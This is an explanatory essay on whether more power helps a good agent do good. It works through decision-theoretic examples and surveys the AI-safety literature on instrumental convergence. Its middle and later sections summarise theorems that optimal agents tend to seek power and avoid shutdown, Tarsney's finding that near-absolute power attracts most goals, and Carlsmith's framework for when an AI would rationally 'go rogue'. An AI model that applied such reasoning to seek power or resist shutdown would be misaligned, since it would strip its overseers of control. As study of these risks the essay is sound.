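# Does more power help a good agent do good?

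## The question and the terms it needs

Power is the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about by its choices. People who want to do good have a reason to want more of it. A charity with a larger budget can vaccinate more children, and a minister can change a rule that a doctor cannot. Whether more power helps in general is a question for decision theory, game theory and ethics. Decision theory studies how to choose when results are uncertain, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

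More power seems to help a good agent do good, because the agent can still do everything it could do before and can ignore any new options that turn out to be useless. Singh (2022), in *A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama*, illustrates this with the story of the prince and the pauper who change places. The prince needs no one's permission to dress in rags, but the pauper needs the prince's permission to enter the palace. Singh concludes that being rich and powerful is almost never a disadvantage. The opposing view is at least as old as Plato, who wanted reluctant rulers, and game theorists have since worked out cases in which an additional option leaves the person who has it worse off.

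### A director and a ministry

In an invented case, a prime minister offers the post of health minister to a hospital director who wants people to be healthier. If she refuses, the post goes to another candidate, and if she accepts, a successor takes over the hospital. The figures below are also invented and are in units of good per year.

| | Hospital | Ministry | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 10 (under her) | 40 (under the other candidate) | 50 |
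| She accepts | 8 (under her successor) | 100 (under her) | 108 |

If she accepts, the ministry produces 100 units and the hospital 8, for a total of 108. If she declines, the hospital produces 10 and the ministry produces 40 under the other candidate, for a total of 50. He is the alternative holder, meaning whoever would have the power if the agent in question did not. Her acceptance therefore adds 58 units, not the 90 she would get by subtracting the hospital's 10 from the ministry's 100. With the hospital still at 8, accepting is the better choice only if the ministry would produce more than 42 units under her. At 41, the public would do better if she stayed at the hospital, even though 41 is more than four times what she achieves there now.

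### Power as a set of options

An agent's option set is everything it could choose in a given position. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses this idea to define power in the debate about instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, including power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The options in his definition are lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, one lottery in the director's set might be opening a night clinic that has a 70 per cent chance of shortening waiting times and a 30 per cent chance of changing nothing. If a donor's money would let her raise the chance of shorter waiting times to 90 per cent, she gains a new lottery and loses none, because she can leave the money unspent.

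Tarsney counts one position as at least as powerful as another when its set contains every lottery in the other's set, and as strictly more powerful when it contains further lotteries too. The donor's money fits this pattern, since the donor can still do everything that was possible before. The ministry does not fit it, because a minister cannot also run the wards of her old hospital, so her set lacks at least one option she had as director. Most people would still reasonably call the minister more powerful, since she can affect far more.

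The definition doesn't mention control over other people, which is what many political theorists mean by power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes two traditions, one that treats power as an ability ("power-to") and one that treats it as control over others ("power-over"). In the first tradition, Thomas Hobbes took power to be a person's present means of obtaining some future apparent good, and Hanna Pitkin traced the word to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, "to be able". In the second, Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship could carry out his own will despite resistance, and Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

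Theorists disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power-over as one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will on others, while Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two concepts are fundamentally different. Pansardi (2012) argues in *Power to and power over* that abilities, like power over others, depend on social relations, so the two expressions refer to two aspects of a single concept. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss accepts that people depend on one another but regards this as a fact about the world that does not change the concept of power as an ability.

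Ability is the better starting point for asking whether power helps a goal, because an agent can sometimes achieve more without anyone having to obey. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would go along. Each of them has complete power over the topping without imposing on the others. Tarsney adds that once people want different things and will not defer, one person can have the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. A health ministry is closer to that situation, because the minister can close a ward only if its staff and patients cannot stop her.

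Seeking, holding, using and keeping power are also different things. An agent seeks power when it acts to enlarge its option set, holds power when it has the larger set, uses power when it chooses an option that the smaller set lacked, and keeps power when it acts to stop the set from shrinking again. The director seeks the ministry if she campaigns for it, holds it from the day she takes office, uses it when she signs an order and keeps it when she does a favour for the prime minister's allies. The political scientist Keith Dowding told the magazine New Philosopher that a person can have power without using it, and Lukes calls power "a potentiality that may never be actualized". The distinction matters in practice because a campaign for power costs money even if it fails, and an army may alarm a neighbouring country even if it never fires a shot.

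### What makes an agent good

An altruistic goal concerns how things go for others, whoever brings it about. If the director's goal is altruistic, 108 units achieved by a rival please her as much as 108 she achieves herself. Wanting to be the person who heals the sick is a different goal, and it can give her a reason to take the post even when the other candidate would do better.

In ordinary usage, "altruism" describes motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* defines an altruistic act as one that a person does at least partly out of a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. The act need not involve sacrifice. If a man is too ill to go to the theatre and calls the box office so that someone else can have his seat, he acts from pure altruism and loses nothing. Motives can also be mixed. The director may look forward to the salary and the official car and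 still have an altruistic goal.

In this report, a good agent is one that has an altruistic goal now. In everyday speech, "good" also tends to imply that the agent's aims will last and that its judgment is sound. But an agent's aims may change over time, which is called value drift. A minister who entered office to improve public health may, five years later, care mostly about staying in office. An agent with an altruistic goal may also have poor judgment. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a benefactor who wrongly believes that she is making someone better off, and whose beneficiary may believe it too. Her motive is admirable in some way, but she ought not to have acted as she did. A minister could keep wanting people to be healthy until her last day in the job and still spend the whole budget on a screening programme that does not work.

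### Expected value, strategy, equilibrium and commitment

The expected value of a lottery is the average worth of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose a dry walk with free hands is worth 10, a soaking 0, and a walk with the umbrella 8 in any weather (the numbers are invented). If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it is worth 8, so the walker should take it. The figures for the hospital and the ministry are also expected values. The 100 is an average over the good and bad ways the director's time in office could go.

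A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that might arise. For example, one strategy is to take the umbrella if the forecast puts the chance of rain above 20 per cent, and otherwise leave it. With the numbers above, this is the best strategy, since both choices are worth 8 at exactly 20 per cent. In Tarsney's definition of power, an agent's lotteries are those its possible strategies produce, so the set covers whole courses of action as well as single acts.

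When several people choose at once, the best plan for one may depend on the plans of the rest. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives an example that could describe two neighbours, each of whom can be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that neighbour gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. Each does best to match the behaviour they expect from the other, because 50 beats 40 when the other is friendly and 20 beats 0 when the other is aggressive. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are therefore both equilibria, although both neighbours prefer the friendly one. In the aggressive equilibrium, a well-meaning neighbour who turns friendly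 alone drops from 20 to 0, and the two can get out only if both change what they expect of each other.

A commitment is a binding limit on one's own later choices that others can see and rely on. Two friends saving for a holiday might open an account that requires both signatures for any withdrawal. Because each gives up the option of emptying it alone, both are willing to pay in. The opposite of commitment is discretion, the freedom to choose at the time of action without being bound by an earlier rule. Myerson credits the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with making game theorists see how much can depend on whether people can bind themselves.

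### Six assumptions behind "more power is never worse"

These terms let us state the argument for more power exactly. If a new set of options contains everything in an agent's present set, its best option is at least as good as the present best. An agent that always picks the best option therefore cannot do worse after the change. The reasoning is valid, but it rests on six assumptions, which the following sections test. If one of them fails, more power may still be better, but this is no longer guaranteed, and somebody has to compare the actual figures. The director, for example, gives up an old option by leaving her hospital, but 108 is still more than 50.

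1. The old options remain available. Singh thinks that a person with resources and power can always leave it all behind and go and live in the woods. Tarsney is more doubtful. Most if not all real choices, he writes, close off some possibilities while opening others, and among the things that the pursuit of power typically forecloses he mentions a quiet, private life.

2. Power costs nothing to gain or keep. A campaign for office takes time and money, and after it comes upkeep, which is whatever the holder must spend, concede or do in order not to lose the power again. One could build the absence of cost into the definition of power, but then, as the philosopher Gallow objects in a passage that Tarsney quotes, the claim that power is useful becomes true by definition and stops being interesting.

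3. Others do not react to it. A contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes this assumption vivid. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only think about its weight, the slope and his own foot. Someone who wants to kick a person down the hill must expect that person to dodge, or to hit back. Against a world that does not respond, additional options can never do harm, because the agent can ignore them. Other people may not ignore them.

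4. The holder's aims stay fixed. Tarsney makes this assumption openly: his agents are certain that what they value will not change and that they will go on pursuing it. Without it, the person who chooses from the larger set in five years' time may be looking for something else in it.

5. The holder judges well. "The best option in the set" has to mean the option that really is best, and an agent can only pick the one that seems best to it. If a new option looks better than the old favourite and is in fact worse, the agent will take it, and the enlargement of the set will have done harm.

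6. Only outcomes matter, not who controls whom. Some moral reasons do not concern anyone's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a mother who holds back advice that she thinks would benefit her adult son, because she feels it is not her place to interfere. A related dispute concerns domination, the condition of being at the mercy of someone else's unrestrained power. The entry on that subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) includes among its central questions whether a person can dominate others merely by having power of a certain structure, or only by exercising or abusing it. If merely having it is enough, a minister could wrong her patients while every one of them grew healthier.

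## Why more options should help any goal, and where the argument stops

The case for more power rests on a short proof. Suppose an agent's option set grows from A to B, and B contains every lottery in A. Given any goal, let L be the lottery in A with the highest expected value for that goal. L is also in B, so the best lottery in B is worth at least as much as L. The agent gains if a new lottery beats L, and otherwise loses nothing because it can still choose L.

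If shorter waiting times are worth 100 and unchanged ones 0, the donor's money raises the expected value of the hospital director's night clinic from 70 to 90. A colleague who cared only about the hospital's car park would neither gain nor lose from the donation. The proof doesn't depend on what the goal is, so it applies to selfish goals as well as good ones.

The argument depends on B containing every lottery in A. Suppose that B lacks one lottery that A has, and that the agent can also mix its options by tossing a coin. A standard theorem of geometry, which Tarsney uses in his proofs, then implies that A serves at least one possible goal better than B does. In the director's case, one such goal is to help only her hospital. The hospital does better under her than under her successor, so a director with that goal would turn down the ministry, however much good she could do elsewhere as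 minister.

### Free information

The inclusion argument works especially well for information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never lowers the expected value available to someone who maximises it. Tarsney explains that new information expands a person's option set. She can ignore the information and act as she would have anyway, so she keeps every old lottery, and she gains strategies in which her action depends on what she learns.

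The walker in the earlier example takes her umbrella because the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and she gets 8. If she has a forecast that is always right, she can leave the umbrella at home on dry days and get 10, which raises her average to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. A forecast that is right only 80 per cent of the time, on wet and dry days alike, still helps. If she follows it, she stays dry without the umbrella on 56 per cent of days, gets soaked on 6 per cent and carries the umbrella on the other 38 per cent, for an average of 8.64. A forecast made by tossing a coin is worthless, but she can ignore it, take the umbrella and still get 8.

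However, the information has to be free. Even a perfect forecast adds only 1.4, so the walker would be worse off buying one for 2. What she knows also has no effect on the weather, but other people may treat her differently once they know she is informed, and in some games this leaves her worse off.

Tarsney treats survival similarly. A dead agent faces a single lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If we idealise a little and assume that a living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, then staying alive preserves that lottery and adds others.

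### From drives to a measure of power

Because the inclusion proof holds for any goal, it might help predict the behaviour of an agent whose goal nobody knows. Writers on artificial intelligence took up this idea because they worried about what very capable machines would do if their designers gave them the wrong aims. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies for the systems to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He concluded that even systems with harmless goals could do harm if their designers were not careful.

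The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He argued that some means improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney points out that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom explicitly used the concept of power much. Later writers did, because an agent that is alive, well informed and rich in resources can do more than one that is not.

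Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model, in which an agent divides its resources among separate regions of the world. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a theory that covers many more environments. Their agent moves step by step among a finite number of states. Each state s carries a reward R(s), and the full list of rewards represents the agent's goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward one step away counts for γ times its face value and a reward two steps away for γ² times. V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can collect from s onwards if it always chooses as well as possible. Since they do not know the goal, Turner and colleagues take an average over many possible goals, weighted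 by their probabilities:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The measure subtracts R(s) because the agent receives it just for being in s and can't control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over an endless future into an average per step. Without this factor, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor with n doors, each leading to a room that the agent can never leave. The reward in each room is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent picks the room with the highest reward, M, and collects γM + γ²M + γ³M + …, which adds up to γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M, so the POWER of the corridor is the average value of M. The probability that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so this average is n/(n + 1).

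| Rooms | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER of the corridor | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Each extra room helps on average, but by less than the one before. The second room adds 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

Turner and colleagues then compare a small position with a large one that offers a copy of everything the small one offers, in the sense that the patterns match even if the states differ. They prove that when any goal's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the large position has more POWER than the small one in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the reverse. A related theorem implies that agents who care about their long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost has only one final screen left, while a player who stays alive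 can still reach thousands of situations. If the rules stay the same and the goal varies, avoiding the ghost is best for most goals.

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in the average is to sit in a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. Moving to the position with more POWER can also be a mistake. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one move leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a position with a POWER of 2/3. The 3/4 position gives access to every lasting outcome worth having that the 2/3 position does, but moving there is the best choice for only a third of goals, because for most goals it is a detour.

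The formula also assumes that the agent has perfect skill. A person at a lottery kiosk could buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second measure, which uses the best plan the agent knows. In their example, the agent can end up in any of five final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards like those in the corridor, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random averages 0.50. An agent that knows how to reach three of the states averages 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five averages 0.83. Similarly, a new minister has gained less power than her title suggests if she does not yet know how to get anything done in her department.

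Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems from agents that always choose optimally to a wide range of other decision procedures. He also shows that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of a procedure's possible settings leads to power-seeking.

### What a random agent would choose

Tarsney asks the simpler question of which position an agent with a randomly chosen goal will choose when it can move to either of two. He assumes very little about how the goal is chosen: no outcome is more likely than any other to receive a high value, every pattern of values is possible, and the agent is practically certain to care about something.

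Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger of two option sets if it contains everything in the smaller set and some extra lotteries. The agent is not certain to choose it, because the extra lotteries don't help with some goals. The colleague who cares only about the car park is indifferent to the clinic donation, and so has no reason to prefer either set.

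Proposition 2 concerns a more generous kind of enlargement, which Tarsney calls interiority. The lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle, and each corner represents the certainty of one outcome. The old option set is a region of this triangle, and the new set surrounds it on every side, so the agent can now go a little further in whatever direction it prefers. Suppose that its best old lottery gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that it values those outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. If the new set lets it shift 0.05 of probability from the worst outcome to the best, it gains 0.05 in expected value. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others can make some gain like this, so a random agent is practically certain to choose the larger set. Money that the director could spend on anything comes closer to this pattern than money for a night clinic.

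The difference between the propositions affects what risks agents will take for more options. Expanding the set of available lotteries in every direction is a definite gain, so any agent that cares about something would accept a small enough risk to get it. If the new set merely includes the old one, an agent may have no use for the added lotteries, in which case it should not accept even the smallest risk to get them.

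Few real choices fit either pattern, and the director's move to the ministry fits neither. Tarsney therefore also tries a looser definition, which counts how much an agent can do regardless of which outcomes are involved, but the results are weaker. Suppose that door 1 leads to a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes X, Y and Z. Door 2 leads to a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Door 2 offers more choice, and if X and Y swapped names, it would offer door 1's lottery and one more. But anyone who prefers X to Y, as half of all random agents do, should go through door 1, even though it leaves them nothing to choose. Tarsney recovers a majority in favour of the larger set only when it contains the relabelled copy of the smaller one with a margin around it.

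### Powers that have no ranking

Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that, given how little he assumes about goals, no scale can assign every position an amount of power such that random agents usually prefer more of it. His proof compares the power to rule something out with the power to make something more likely.

Suppose a hospital board has three candidates for chief surgeon. A member with a veto can strike one name, and a fair lottery then decides between the other two. A member with a recommendation can raise one candidate's chance to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. Members who are easy to please would be happy with any candidate but one. Members who are hard to please think only one candidate is any good. Each row of the table gives the expected values of the two powers to one kind of member.

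| | With the veto | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (values 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please (values 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased member does better with the veto, since striking out the one bad candidate guarantees a good one, while the recommendation leaves the bad candidate a 1/5 chance of being chosen. The recommendation is better for the hard-to-please member, who could veto only one of the two bad candidates and would leave the good one with a 1/2 chance.

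Many members are somewhere in between. Suppose a member values the best candidate at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at m. The veto is then worth (1 + m)/2 and the recommendation 3/5 + m/5, so the veto is worth more when m is above 1/3 and the recommendation is worth more when m is below it. If the three values are independent random numbers, like the rewards in the corridor, m exceeds 1/3 two times out of three, and most members prefer the veto. If most members are hard to please, so that m is usually below 1/3, most prefer the recommendation. We can't tell which power a random member would be more likely to choose without knowing which kind of goal is common.

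The same thing happens with more than three outcomes. With n outcomes, the easily pleased agent gets 1 from the veto and (n + 1)/(n + 2) from the recommendation, while the hard-to-please agent gets 1/(n − 1) and 3/(n + 2). When n is 10, these values are 1 and 0.92 for the easily pleased agent, and 0.11 and 0.25 for the hard-to-please agent.

This difficulty nearly vanishes for an agent that can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, either kind of board member could secure their best outcome and get 1, the highest possible value. Nobody has absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose a board member could give a favourite candidate a 99 per cent chance and leave half a per cent for each of the others. The hard-to-please member would get 0.99, far more than from the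 veto or the recommendation. The easily pleased member would get 0.995, only slightly less than from the veto.

Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt agents with most goals, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. By contrast, he says, even the most powerful people in a world like the present one cannot hope for that much power. A health minister needs money from the finance ministry, votes in parliament and the cooperation of doctors. Whether her position is better than another depends on what she wants to do with it.

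### Whether useful power is worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that power with no downsides is bound to be useful, but that the same is true of birthday candles. If power instead means having more options, he doubts that it always helps. More options take longer to think about, and people who have more of them than their neighbours may face resentment and competition that damage their relationships.

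Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but replies that they are still informative because they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to improve their position, and because they group survival, information and money together. He also notes that Gallow's cost-free power is relative to what a particular agent wants, whereas a set of lotteries is not. As for the lack of realism, economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games, although no real game lasts for ever. This is a fair defence of the propositions as mathematics, but it does not help the director much. She already knows that a larger budget would be worth something to her, and needs to find out whether it is worth what she would have to give up to get it.

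Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Even a small detour can be counterproductive. An agent whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible should go straight to the shop, because stopping to gather resources or improve its mind would delay the milk.

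Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and give them more choices later. He does not find a general tendency to seek survival, resources or better thinking, and he does not regard a tendency towards more choices as a tendency towards power in any ordinary sense. Tarsney is more favourable to the idea that such agents would seek survival, but only on the assumption that a living agent can get the same outcome by doing nothing as it would have got by dying.

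Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom joined. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Arguments that AI would be catastrophic need an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In Thorstad's view, neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish that claim.

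His distinction matters especially for altruistic goals, because acquiring power often harms other people and an altruist counts that harm. A selfish bank robber who escapes has the money and has lost nothing he cares about, but an altruist who robs a bank to help the poor has to subtract the harm to the bank's customers and staff from the good the money does.

### Choosing with a known altruistic goal

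The theorems about random goals are meant for situations in which nobody knows what the agent wants, but the hospital director knows what she wants. The inclusion proof still applies to her, because it covers every goal, but a result about most goals may not hold for hers. If two thirds of all possible goals favoured the veto on the hospital board, this would not help her decide whether to prefer it, since she can work that out by looking at the three candidates.

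Thorstad makes the same objection to the shuffled goals of Turner and colleagues. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Shuffling the values produces an agent who thinks robbery is mildly good and help is terrible. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most of the shuffled versions favour a crime. But Thorstad acts on the values he has, so the longer list does not make it any more likely that he will commit a crime, or that he could easily have turned out to be a criminal.

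Counting options can also mislead when many of them are alike. Thorstad proposes replacing the single state in which a machine is switched off with a large network of states called Dreamland. The machine can move around in Dreamland but can never leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. By the theorem about large positions, most shuffled goals would favour going to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with. In the corridor, the best of four rooms averages 0.80 only because the rooms' rewards are independent. If all four rooms always have the same reward, the average is 0.50, as it is for a single room. Similarly, a minister who can choose among forty designs for a hospital logo has more options than one who has to use the old logo, but those options don't help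 patients.

Power in the sense of Turner and colleagues can therefore serve any goal. Thorstad remarks that an agent that seeks it may want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. So a good agent's interest in power is not evidence of a hidden selfish motive. But POWER is an average over all sorts of goals, so the theory doesn't guarantee that more of it will improve patients' health.

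Two altruists with different goals could reasonably disagree about which of two jobs would give them more useful power. A relief official whose main concern is to prevent a famine would accept many different outcomes as long as there is no famine, so a veto over bad decisions may be worth more to her than the means to promote a favourite project. A medical researcher who wants to cure a rare disease would be satisfied by few outcomes, because most leave the disease uncured, so she has more use for a large budget than for a veto.

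Bostrom's formulation, which refers to the chances that a goal will be realised, also needs care. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such claims require an account of what it is to promote a goal. One answer is that promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it. This suits the cure for the disease, which either exists or does not, but public health improves by degrees. A measure that slightly improves the health of millions may promote the director's goal without completing it. Expected value suits a goal like hers better, since it counts partial success.

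### Whether altruists gain more from additional power

There is an argument that altruists have a special reason to want more power. A selfish person's needs run out fairly quickly. A second car is worth less to him than the first, and a tenth is worth very little. An altruist with the same money can help one person after another, and there are many people to help. If her returns diminish more slowly than his, additional power should be worth more to her.

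In favourable cases this is partly right. Suppose a charity can vaccinate children at a constant cost and many are still waiting, so twice the budget protects twice as many children. Suppose a selfish man's satisfaction grows with the square root of his wealth, so four times the wealth makes him twice as satisfied. Each is offered a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of tripling what they have and a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. If the value of each one's present position is set at 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the charity and 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, to the man, so the charity should accept it and the man should refuse. It does not follow that power is worth more to the charity in some absolute sense, because the calculation does not measure vaccinations and the man's satisfaction on a common scale.

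However, the result comes from the size of the goal, and an altruistic goal can be small while a selfish one is enormous. Someone who wants a village to have a clean well needs no more money for that goal once the well is working. A man who wants to be richer than everyone else on earth may find his first hundred million nearly useless and the last few billion decisive. Altruists and egoists can each be easy or hard to please, in Tarsney's terms. His model also limits how long any agent can keep gaining from more power. It has finitely many outcomes, so every goal has a best one, and an agent that can already bring this about with near certainty has almost nothing to gain from more power. The diminishing returns in the corridor come from averaging over random goals, and the formula is the same for altruistic and selfish ones.

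An altruist cares about the total amount of good, so the value of her spending also depends on how much others already spend on the problem. Suppose the total benefit is the square root of total spending. If nobody else contributes, her first unit of money adds 1 and her second adds 0.41. If others already spend 100 units, her first unit adds 0.0499 and her second adds 0.0496. Her returns now hardly diminish, but each unit does only about a twentieth as much good as her first would have done if she were the only donor. A selfish man's first unit is usually worth a great deal to him, because strangers seldom pay for his comforts. Slowly diminishing returns can therefore mean that an altruist has found a vast unmet need, or only that she is a small donor to a cause that already has plenty of money.

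## What it costs to gain power and keep it

The hospital director only had to say yes to the prime minister's offer, but most powerful posts attract several contenders. Someone who tries for one and fails may end up worse off than if she had never tried. Whoever wins must use part of the new power to keep it. The argument that more power is never worse leaves out both the risk of failing and the power used to stay in the post.

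### The risk of a failed bid

Suppose that an agent's present position is worth V_low to its goal, a more powerful position is worth V_high, and the position after a failed bid is worth V_fail. If the bid fails with probability p, its expected value is (1 − p) × V_high + p × V_fail. The bid makes sense as long as this is at least V_low, so the highest risk of failure worth accepting is

p\* = (V_high − V_low)/(V_high − V_fail)

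If V_high is 0.8, the present position is worth 0.5 and V_fail is 0, then p\*, the highest chance of failure the agent should accept, is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The agent should therefore not try for the powerful position if the chance of failure is 40 per cent, even though that position is 60 per cent better than its present one. If failure would only return the agent to its present position, V_fail is 0.5 and p\* is 1, so the agent should try if it has any chance of success. If the campaign itself lowers both V_high and V_fail by 0.1, p\* falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

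For an altruist, V_fail includes what other people achieve. Suppose the director had to resign from the hospital to campaign for the ministry. If she lost, her successor would produce 8 units at the hospital and the other candidate 40 at the ministry, for a total of 48. That is only 2 less than if she had stayed out, so p\* is 58/60, or about 0.97, and she should run even if she is very unlikely to win. But her candidacy might split the reformers' vote and hand the ministry to a third candidate, who would produce only 10 there. Failure would then leave a total of 18, and p\* would fall to 58/90, or about 0.64.

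The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighs success against failure in a similar way in an essay on when it would be rational for AI systems to "go rogue" by seeking power in ways people did not intend. He thinks writers on the subject, including himself in earlier work, relied too loosely on the idea that power is useful for most goals. In his framework, an AI compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. Its choice depends on the chance of success, how much it values the power, how much it objects to what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfactory the alternative is.

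Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She puts her chance of getting away with it at 50 per cent, and even if she succeeds she will have to live abroad under a false name. At those odds the theft makes sense only if she would gain more by succeeding than she would lose by failing. Suppose her present life is worth 60 to her, life as a rich fugitive 80 and prison 0. Then p\*, the highest chance of failure she should accept, is 20/80, or 0.25, and her actual chance of failure is twice that. If she also dislikes lying and stealing enough to take 20 off the value of success, she would gain nothing even if she were certain to succeed.

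Much of the older literature on AI risk imagines a machine so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world by many different routes, with little chance of failure. Such a machine could disregard the consequences of failing and could probably find a route it did not object to, so even a slight preference for having power would be enough to motivate it. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible but far from certain, and he treats it as an extreme case. He also notes that an agent may end up with less than it set out to gain, because a country may have to destroy much of what it conquers, and an agent that needs allies has to share with them.

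### When extra resources cost more than they add

If an agent has resources R and needs m(R) of them to keep its power, it has R − m(R) left for its goal. One more unit of resources adds 1 − m'(R) to what is left, where m'(R) is the extra upkeep that unit requires. More resources therefore help only while m'(R) is below 1.

For example, suppose that m(R) = R²/200, so that upkeep grows faster than resources.

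| Resources | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | 12.5 | 50 | 112.5 |
| Left for the goal | 37.5 | 50 | 37.5 |

Up to 100, each extra unit adds less than a unit of upkeep, and beyond 100 it adds more. An agent with 150 still has some left for its goal after upkeep, and may not notice that it would achieve more with 100. Upkeep might grow this way because having more attracts more determined competitors, or because it alarms rivals who would have left a weaker agent alone. If upkeep is instead a fixed sum, m'(R) is zero and the agent can use all of any increase for its goal.

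Suppose that the director, once she is minister, has to spend 30 of the ministry's 100 units on staying in office. She builds a clinic where the prime minister's allies need votes rather than where patients need doctors, and she spends working days at party meetings. The ministry then produces 70 and the hospital 8, so accepting the post still produces 78, compared with 50 if she refuses. (The other candidate's 40 already excludes what he would spend on staying in office.) Refusing would be better only if she had to spend more than 58 units on staying in office.

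But she should turn down a further department that would produce 20 units and add 25 to her upkeep, because the total would fall from 78 to 73. Upkeep also lowers the highest risk she should take to get the post. In the case with the third candidate, success is now worth 78 instead of 108, so p\* drops from 0.64 to 28/60, or 0.47.

### Whom a ruler has to pay

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain whom rulers reward to stay in power and what form the rewards take. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow presented it at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, a 2002 article by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, already contains the core of the model. They assume that leaders want to stay in office, since nobody can pursue any other political aim without holding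 it, so the assumption covers well-meaning leaders as well as greedy ones.

The selectorate, of size S, consists of everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a modern democracy it is the electorate, and in a one-party state it may be the party's members. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group of them that can keep the leader in power. Each round, the leader spends her resources on public goods, which benefit everyone, and on private rewards, such as contracts and bribes, which go only to members of her coalition. She keeps the rest. A challenger then makes a rival offer, and he replaces her if he draws away enough of her backers and assembles a winning coalition of his own.

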